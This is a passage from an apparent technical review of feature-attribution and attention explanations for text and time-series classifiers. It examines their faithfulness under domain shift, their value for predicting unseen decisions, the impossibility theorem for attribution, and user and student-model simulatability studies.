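Conflicts like this led Zhao and colleagues to distrust sufficiency altogether. On AGNews, DeepLIFT scored below random on sufficiency in every period, while input times gradient scored 26% to 32% above random. Yet in the last period, FRESH reached an F1 of 81.6 with the tokens DeepLIFT selected and 73.7 with the tokens input times gradient selected.

They then checked how often FRESH, which reads only the selected tokens, gave the same label as the full-text classifier. On later Yelp reviews, it agreed about 80% of the time with DeepLIFT's tokens and 55% with those of input times gradient, again the reverse of their ranking by sufficiency. Since this conflict also appears on texts from the training period, they conclude that sufficiency is a doubtful measure there too.

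The doubt is reasonable, but FRESH doesn't measure faithfulness any better. Like ROAR, it trains a new classifier, which may reproduce the label from words that the original classifier didn't rely on.

FRESH and HardKuma mostly lost accuracy over time along with their full-text counterparts. Where they did badly in a later period, they had usually done badly from the start. HardKuma's F1 on Yelp was 19.4 in the training period and 20.1 in the next, against 39.1 and 43.3 for the full-text LSTM. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest using HardKuma on later texts only if it matched the full-text model on texts from the training period. This check is useful, but passing it would not guarantee equal losses later. On digital music, FRESH lost 13 points by the last period, while full-text BERT lost 11.

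### Training a classifier to have better maps

Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, tried to raise the scores by changing the classifier. Their training method, REGEX, adds two things to ordinary fine-tuning:

- It penalises the classifier if small changes to the word embeddings change its output, and if its training error has a steep gradient.
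- It computes an integrated-gradients map of each text, masks the lowest-scoring tokens, and trains the attention weights on both the full and the masked text to resemble the map.

Training takes about twice as long. Li and colleagues used the same 18 tests as Chrysostomou and Aletras and report higher scores in most of them. They include the random scores as well, so the same correction is possible:

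| Test | Ordinary training, map / random | Ratio | REGEX, map / random | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST to IMDb, comprehensiveness of scaled attention | 0.54 / 0.23 | 2.35 | 0.75 / 0.19 | 3.95 |
| Pantry to instruments, sufficiency of scaled attention | 0.42 / 0.17 | 2.47 | 0.81 / 0.55 | 1.47 |
| Instruments to digital music, comprehensiveness of attention | 0.20 / 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.16 / 0.12 | 1.33 |

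The first row shows a real improvement. In the second, the raw score nearly doubles, but the REGEX classifier keeps much of its confidence on any selection of words, including a random one. The ratio is a little unfair here, because sufficiency can't exceed 1 and a random score of 0.55 limits the ratio to about 1.8. The difference between the map's score and the random score is a fairer measure, and it hardly changed, from 0.25 to 0.26. In the third row, attention on the Amazon reviews went from worse than random to better than random, though Li and colleagues count it as a failure because its raw comprehensiveness fell.

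Most of the benefit seems to come from the penalties. On held-out SST sentences, scaled attention's comprehensiveness was 0.56 with the full method, 0.54 without the training on maps and 0.33 without the penalties. REGEX produces a different classifier, which may be easier to explain, so it doesn't improve the maps of a classifier already in use. The new classifier can also be less accurate on shifted inputs. The digital music classifier's F1 on pantry reviews fell from 64.6 to 61.0.

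### SHAP and attention in 2026

*Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models* (Firmawan and Darnoto, July 2026) compares SHAP with last-layer attention in four transformers, on IMDb reviews and on tweets labelled as hate speech or not. It measures how much confidence changes when each method's top one, three or five tokens are masked. Masking SHAP's tokens caused the larger change in all 24 comparisons. With the most accurate model, DeBERTa, masking SHAP's top five tokens changed confidence by 49.3% on IMDb and 39.8% on the tweets, compared with 33.2% and 25.1% for attention.

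Firmawan and Darnoto fine-tuned each model separately on each dataset, so every removal score comes from the domain the classifier was trained on, and the study does not test shifted inputs despite its title. It also badly needs a random baseline, because removing five tokens deletes about 2% of an average review but a quarter of an average tweet. SHAP has an advantage because it computes its scores by masking tokens, as the test does. The removal score uses the absolute change, so a token whose removal makes the classifier *more* confident counts in the map's favour.

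Hate speech makes up 5.8% of the tweets, so a classifier that always answered "not hate" would be right 94.2% of the time, more often than any of the four models. With an accuracy of 91.3% on this data, DeBERTa could reach a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of at most about 76, but its reported macro F1 is 89.8. Either the description of the test data or the results must contain an error.

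Firmawan and Darnoto used the same 50 neutral sentences to measure consistency across domains. They define consistency as the rank correlation between SHAP and attention, but they report separate values for SHAP (0.55 to 0.64) and attention (0.36 to 0.47), which a correlation between the two can't produce. If the values really compare the film-review classifier with the hate-speech classifier, low agreement is not a fault, because the classifiers perform different tasks and should be expected to use different words.

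### New sensors, athletes and hospitals

There are few equivalent tests for time series, and none found here compares attention or class activation maps with a random baseline under shift. The closest is in *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026). Its method learns a dictionary of patterns, rebuilds each series from a few of them, and explains a prediction by the patterns whose removal changes it. *TimeSAE* compares this method with two other trained explainers and with integrated gradients under several shifts, including a change to a different set of wearable sensors and a change from elite to intermediate long jumpers.

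TimeSAE had the best scores under every shift. On wearable sensors, removing the parts of the input it marked as relevant gave a faithfulness score of 1.98, compared with 1.22 for integrated gradients. Without scores for random maps, we can't tell how much of either score a meaningless map would also get.

Oublal and colleagues also say that their method, TimeSAE, loses much less under shift than the others. Their comparison gives held-out scores only for energy data, where the models forecast instead of classifying, and the result there depends on the measure. On data from another country, the removal score fell by 0.03 for TimeSAE and by 0.08 for integrated gradients. But the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures the match with the readings designated as relevant, fell from 0.741 to 0.641 for TimeSAE and only from 0.418 to 0.388 for integrated gradients.

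The closest evidence on new hospitals comes from image classifiers. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) examines whether the maps reveal individual mistakes when a chest X-ray classifier is moved to another hospital. The maps changed between hospitals but did not identify the errors. For the convolutional network, the relation between how plausible a map looked and whether the diagnosis was right reversed at the second hospital, so a rule of thumb that doctors had learned at the first would have misled them there.

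The study also makes a point that applies directly to sequences. A class activation map only divides the class score among positions, so a map that seems to confirm the label gives a doctor who has already seen the score no independent evidence for it.

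## Predicting decisions on unseen inputs

In the domain-shift tests, researchers computed a new map for every unfamiliar review and scored it. But a developer often wants to look at maps of a few dozen familiar inputs and predict what the classifier will do with future ones. Predictive value is how much an explanation of some inputs lets someone infer about decisions on others.

Predictive value is different from faithfulness. A map can be faithful for one input but not help predict the label of another, like the "Posting" map when the classifier runs on web pages. A map can also help predict labels without being faithful. If training tends to produce a certain attention pattern together with a certain rule, the pattern predicts the rule even in networks that don't use the pattern to apply it.

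### Two rules that fit the same brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. (This Li is not the Li of the REGEX training method.) Two rules fit the training data. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point when the string is read from left to right.

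| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where such strings occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Accept | Accept | Training and held-out data |
| `((()` | Reject | Reject | Training and held-out data |
| `())(` | Accept | Reject | Shifted data only |

The networks had one to three layers and differed in their number of attention heads, random seeds and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). All of them classified at least 99% of the held-out strings correctly, which a network could achieve with either rule. The researchers then used 1,000 shifted strings of the third kind to find out which rule each network had learned.

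Sixty-six networks accepted every shifted string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule requires. Many of the others fell in between, but 18 one-layer networks accepted the shifted strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it wrongly accepts half of the familiar strings that should be rejected. So even a faithful explanation of their decisions on familiar strings would have revealed little about their decisions on shifted ones.

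### Attention heads that forecast the rule

Li and colleagues examined the attention from the end-of-string marker, where the network computes its label. They call a position a violation if the closing brackets up to that point outnumber the opening ones. In `())(`, only the third position is a violation. A head tracks violations if it gives them all more weight than the other positions, or all less. For this string, the weights (0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.05, 0.3) both qualify, with the remaining attention on the start and end markers. They call a head hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both violations and other positions.

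Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the shifted strings. But only 68% of the networks that rejected most of the shifted strings had such a head. A network can reject them without one because evenly spread attention is enough to check the nesting rule. If an opening bracket counts as +1 and a closing bracket as −1, the average up to any position is negative exactly when that position is a violation. A second layer can then check whether any of these averages is negative.

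The 96% is less impressive than it sounds, since two-layer networks tended towards nesting anyway. A better measure is the AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen other one, which is 0.5 by chance. In random splits of the networks, the presence of a hierarchical head gave an AUROC of 0.85, but depth, width and weight decay alone gave 0.95, so someone who knew how similar networks had turned out didn't need to look inside. When the test networks had a combination of depth and weight decay that was missing from the fitting data, the AUROC from these settings fell to 0.54, while the heads still gave 0.73. Attention is therefore most useful for forecasting when there are no comparable networks to learn from.

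Li and colleagues also studied 79 language models that turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can learn to move the first auxiliary verb or to follow the grammatical rule and move the main clause's auxiliary verb. Both rules move the same word in the training sentences, but different words in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Fifty-nine models had an attention head that put more than a fifth of its attention on the main auxiliary in sentences like those in training. Based on the published precision and recall, about 45 of these 59 mostly followed the grammatical rule on sentences where the two rules differ, compared with about 8 of the other 20.

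This forecast is useful but far from certain. A head that finds the first auxiliary would produce the same pattern on the familiar sentences, so the pattern alone can't show which rule the head follows.

### When removing the pattern strengthens the rule

To test whether the bracket networks needed their attention patterns, Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. The effect depended on the type of hierarchical head:

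- A **violation-detecting head** attends more to violations than to other positions. Networks with such a head on the shifted strings followed the nesting rule less after the change.
- A **sign-matching head** attends to violations if the last bracket is a violation, and to the other positions if it is not. Networks with this kind of head on the shifted strings followed the nesting rule *more* after the change.

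Sign-matching heads were therefore correlated with the nesting rule across the population of networks, even though they worked against it within each network. One plausible reason is that every shifted string ends with equal counts, so its last bracket is never a violation. A sign-matching head then attends to the harmless positions and away from those that show the string is badly nested. Uniform attention restores some weight to those positions. Li and colleagues suggest that such heads either are side effects of learning the nesting rule or malfunction on shifted data.

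This surprising result depends on how the heads are classified. Li and colleagues classified them by their behaviour on familiar strings for the forecasts, but by their behaviour on shifted strings in this experiment. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on shifted ones. When the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, flattening the heads' attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. So the conflict between prediction and cause is real, but it is less clear for heads that can be identified without shifted data. In the question-forming models, flattening the predictive heads changed behaviour on shifted sentences by less than one percentage point.

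Flattening all the attention lowered accuracy on familiar bracket strings by only 0.6% on average. The correlation between the effects on familiar and shifted strings was only 0.24, which may partly be because the effects on familiar strings were too small to correlate strongly with anything. The result is still a problem for removal tests on held-out inputs, including the 2019 experiments on attention. Familiar strings can be classified by counting alone, so a network that has lost its nesting mechanism may still classify them correctly and fail only on strings for which counting gives the wrong answer.

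The study shows that attention on familiar inputs can predict behaviour under shift, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers knew the two candidate rules in advance and had many networks with known outcomes. A developer usually has one classifier and no list of the rules it might have learned. The prediction is also about which general rule a network follows, and it gives the label of an individual string only because each rule treats all the shifted strings alike.

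### Causal features and errors on shifted prompts

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) found that features with a causal role were better predictors of whether the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer a prompt correctly. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two bounds. To solve this properly, the model should check whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one.

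The researchers first searched for the part of the model's internal state that represents each of these facts. They identified it by copying that part from one prompt's run into another's and checking that the answer changed accordingly. They then used it to assess each new prompt:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and copy the relevant part of its internal state.
2. Insert this part into runs on several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
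3. Count how often the resulting answers agree with what the new prompt's own answer implies. Frequent agreement suggests that the new answer is correct.

The shifted prompts kept the task but changed details such as the language, wording or currency sign. When lira signs replaced dollar signs, this method had an AUROC of 0.86 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.63 for the model's own confidence. The method ranked first on eight of the ten shifted tasks.

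That comparison changes both the features and the method. A more direct test trains the same simple predictor on the causal part of the state and, separately, on the rest. The causal part did better on seven of the ten shifted tasks. Two of its three losses were by 0.01 or less, but in the third, on a set of rephrased prompts, it scored 0.67 compared with 0.75 for the rest of the state.

The causal method also requires a good account of how the model solves the task. On multiple-choice exam questions, it did slightly worse than confidence on familiar prompts. Huang and colleagues think this is because the questions cover many subjects and share little but their format. They also found that some features in early layers strongly affected the answer but poorly predicted whether it was correct. The model probably computes these features easily whether or not it answers correctly.

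These results are compatible with the bracket study. Huang and colleagues had access to each shifted prompt and read the model's state while it processed that prompt, whereas Li and colleagues predicted behaviour from familiar strings alone. Huang and colleagues' result supports looking for causes when the task stays the same and its solution is known. The bracket study shows that a feature without a supporting causal role can still predict behaviour. Only the bracket study used anything like a heat map, since Huang and colleagues' features don't assign scores to input positions.

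### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP and integrated gradients can't reliably answer some questions about inputs close to the one they explain. For example, a user might ask whether increasing a sensor reading would raise the class score, or whether changing it would affect the score at all. The theorem has five premises:

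1. **Completeness.** The scores in the map add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline inputs.
2. **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each reading, a reading's score depends only on its own function.
3. **A distant baseline.** The readings vary continuously, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the question concerns.
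4. **A rich class of models.** Whatever a model does inside the neighbourhood, the class contains models that do the same there but follow different piecewise linear functions outside it. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for this.
5. **No other information.** The user answers the question from the score alone.

The sensitivity of a procedure for turning the score into an answer is how often it detects the behaviour in question, and its specificity is how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent, both measured on the least favourable model. By the theorem, the two add up to at most 1 for any such procedure, and a coin toss already achieves 1.

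A single reading is enough to show why. Suppose it equals 1 and the baseline is 0. By completeness, its score must be $f(1) - f(0)$. Here are three possible models, each with $f(0) = 0$ and $f(1) = 1$:

| Model | Between 0 and 0.8 | From 0.8 to 1.2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises to 0.8 | Keeps rising to 1.2 | 1 |
| B | Rises to 1.2 | Falls to 0.8 | 1 |
| C | Rises to 1 | Stays at 1 | 1 |

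A slightly higher reading would raise A's output, lower B's and leave C's unchanged, but all three have the same score. The general proof works the same way. Whatever the model does near the input, its behaviour further away can be adjusted to produce any desired score.

"No better than guessing" describes the worst case over a class of models, so it doesn't mean every SHAP map is useless. If the model is known to be linear, SHAP gives the correct answer to both questions. The gradient shows whether a small enough change would matter, though not what a larger change would do. But Bilodeau and colleagues found that the problem extends beyond specially constructed cases. For a simple family of curves with a random coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear score was wrong between 25% and 50% of the time.

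They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and checked the maps against the effect of varying one feature at a time. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. Every method was close to chance on the images, but each test varied a single pixel, which is demanding for a map meant to show regions.

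The theorem doesn't cover attention weights or class activation maps, because their scores don't add up to a difference from a baseline. They have a similar limitation, though. For example, a class activation map can show that a stretch of a curve contributed +3, but not whether higher readings there would have contributed more or less. The theorem also doesn't cover deleting a word, because a word is either present or absent. Occlusion measures the effect of deletion directly, at least for the chosen filler.

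The result shows that completeness can't guarantee predictive value, even for small changes to one input. It doesn't prove that maps of film reviews carry no information about decisions on restaurant reviews. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model on altered inputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether a 5% change in a reading can move the output by more than 1%. Their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting this with five runs. The number of runs needed rises steeply when features change together, to about 20,000 for ten features.

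### Whether heat maps help people predict a classifier

Simulatability is how well someone can predict a model's outputs with the help of its explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes it as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor is a person or a language model. In practice, simulatability also depends on how much the predictor can learn from a few examples.

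Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish two ways to test whether people can predict a model's output. In forward simulation, a person predicts the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input with its output and explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version. The researchers tested 32 trained undergraduates on classifiers that labelled film-review sentences or predicted people's incomes. For forward simulation, participants studied 16 examples, predicted the outputs for new ones, studied the same 16 with explanations and then predicted again. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so guessing the true label would not help.

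Over both tasks combined, LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from 71%. On film reviews it raised accuracy by 1 point, from 63%, with a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way, so the study can't rule out a useful effect on text. The income result needs replication because it is the only significant one among ten comparisons of methods and datasets.

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, gave people more opportunity to learn. Their 173 participants guessed whether a classifier would label a hotel review genuine or fake, then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence and saw the output update as they typed. They saw heat maps for the 20 training reviews but not for the 10 test reviews.

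| Explanation of BERT during training | Correct guesses | Fall in confidence from edits, training | Fall in confidence from edits, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| Word weights and word list from a linear model | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

Integrated gradients helped people manipulate the reviews whose maps they could see, but had no measurable benefit on other reviews. Highlights and a list of 20 typical words for each label, both taken from a simple linear model trained to imitate BERT, did help with other reviews. The linear model matched BERT on about 88% of the reviews used to train it, so its weights didn't faithfully describe how BERT worked. Still, this approximate summary of many decisions was more useful than maps of individual ones for predicting how the classifier would label new texts.

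None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses, even when the classifier was a linear model and the highlights showed its exact weights. This is strong evidence that a map can be faithful without helping people predict the classifier's decisions. People may be unable to add up many small pieces of evidence in their heads.

The available user study for time series measured whether participants said they understood a classifier's predictions, rather than whether they could predict its decisions correctly. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021), participants said that the explanation helped them understand the prediction in 86 of 200 cases with LIME and 82 of 200 with SHAP. Without an explanation, they said they understood it in 7 of 200. However, Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how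 much the explanations helped them.

### Student models in place of people

A neural network can learn from thousands of maps, which a person can't. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, trained student networks to imitate a BERT classifier of film reviews, the teacher. During training, some students also received the 10% of tokens that a map of the teacher's decision ranked highest. No student received a map at test time, so a map that secretly encoded the label would not help. These are the percentages of test reviews on which student and teacher agreed:

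| Tokens highlighted in training | BERT student, 1,000 reviews | LSTM student, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 71.1 |
| Random | 90.6 | 75.8 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 77.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 78.8 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 78.1 |

Attention was the most useful map for BERT students and among the best for LSTM students. This is the strongest evidence that attention maps help predict decisions on held-out texts. But random highlights improved the LSTM student by 4.7 points, so most of its 7-point gain with attention can't be attributed to what the map highlighted.

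The students may also have learned to judge film reviews in general rather than to predict the teacher. The teacher labelled 93.5% of reviews correctly, so a student can agree with it most of the time just by recognising praise and criticism. In a separate experiment, highlights marked by people also made students more accurate, although those highlights contained no information about any classifier. A stricter test would measure how often students reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

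The ranking also differed from that of removal tests, where LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency despite being among the least useful maps for students. Pruthi and colleagues then gave 30 crowdworkers a similar task, with half of the reviews chosen from the teacher's mistakes. Accuracy was 69% after training with attention maps, 68% with LIME and 75% with random highlights, and none of the differences was significant.

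A map's usefulness to a student model may depend on how easily the model can learn it. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, inserted maps from translation models into the attention of smaller transformers. Attention maps were again among the most helpful. They were also the easiest for a separate transformer to reproduce, and maps that were easier to reproduce tended to help more. However, a map can be easy to learn without being faithful. The result is also weaker evidence of predictive value because the students received the maps at test time as well as in training.

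Recent studies often use a language model as the simulator, which is cheaper than recruiting people. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares this approach with student training on question-answering models. For heat maps converted into sentences, the results of the two approaches were weakly or even negatively correlated, so a map that helped a language model make predictions on the spot did not necessarily help a student learn. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language-model simulators can bypass the explanation. A simulator that can already do the task can often guess the classifier's answer from the input, so its accuracy is informative only when compared with its accuracy with a missing or random explanation.
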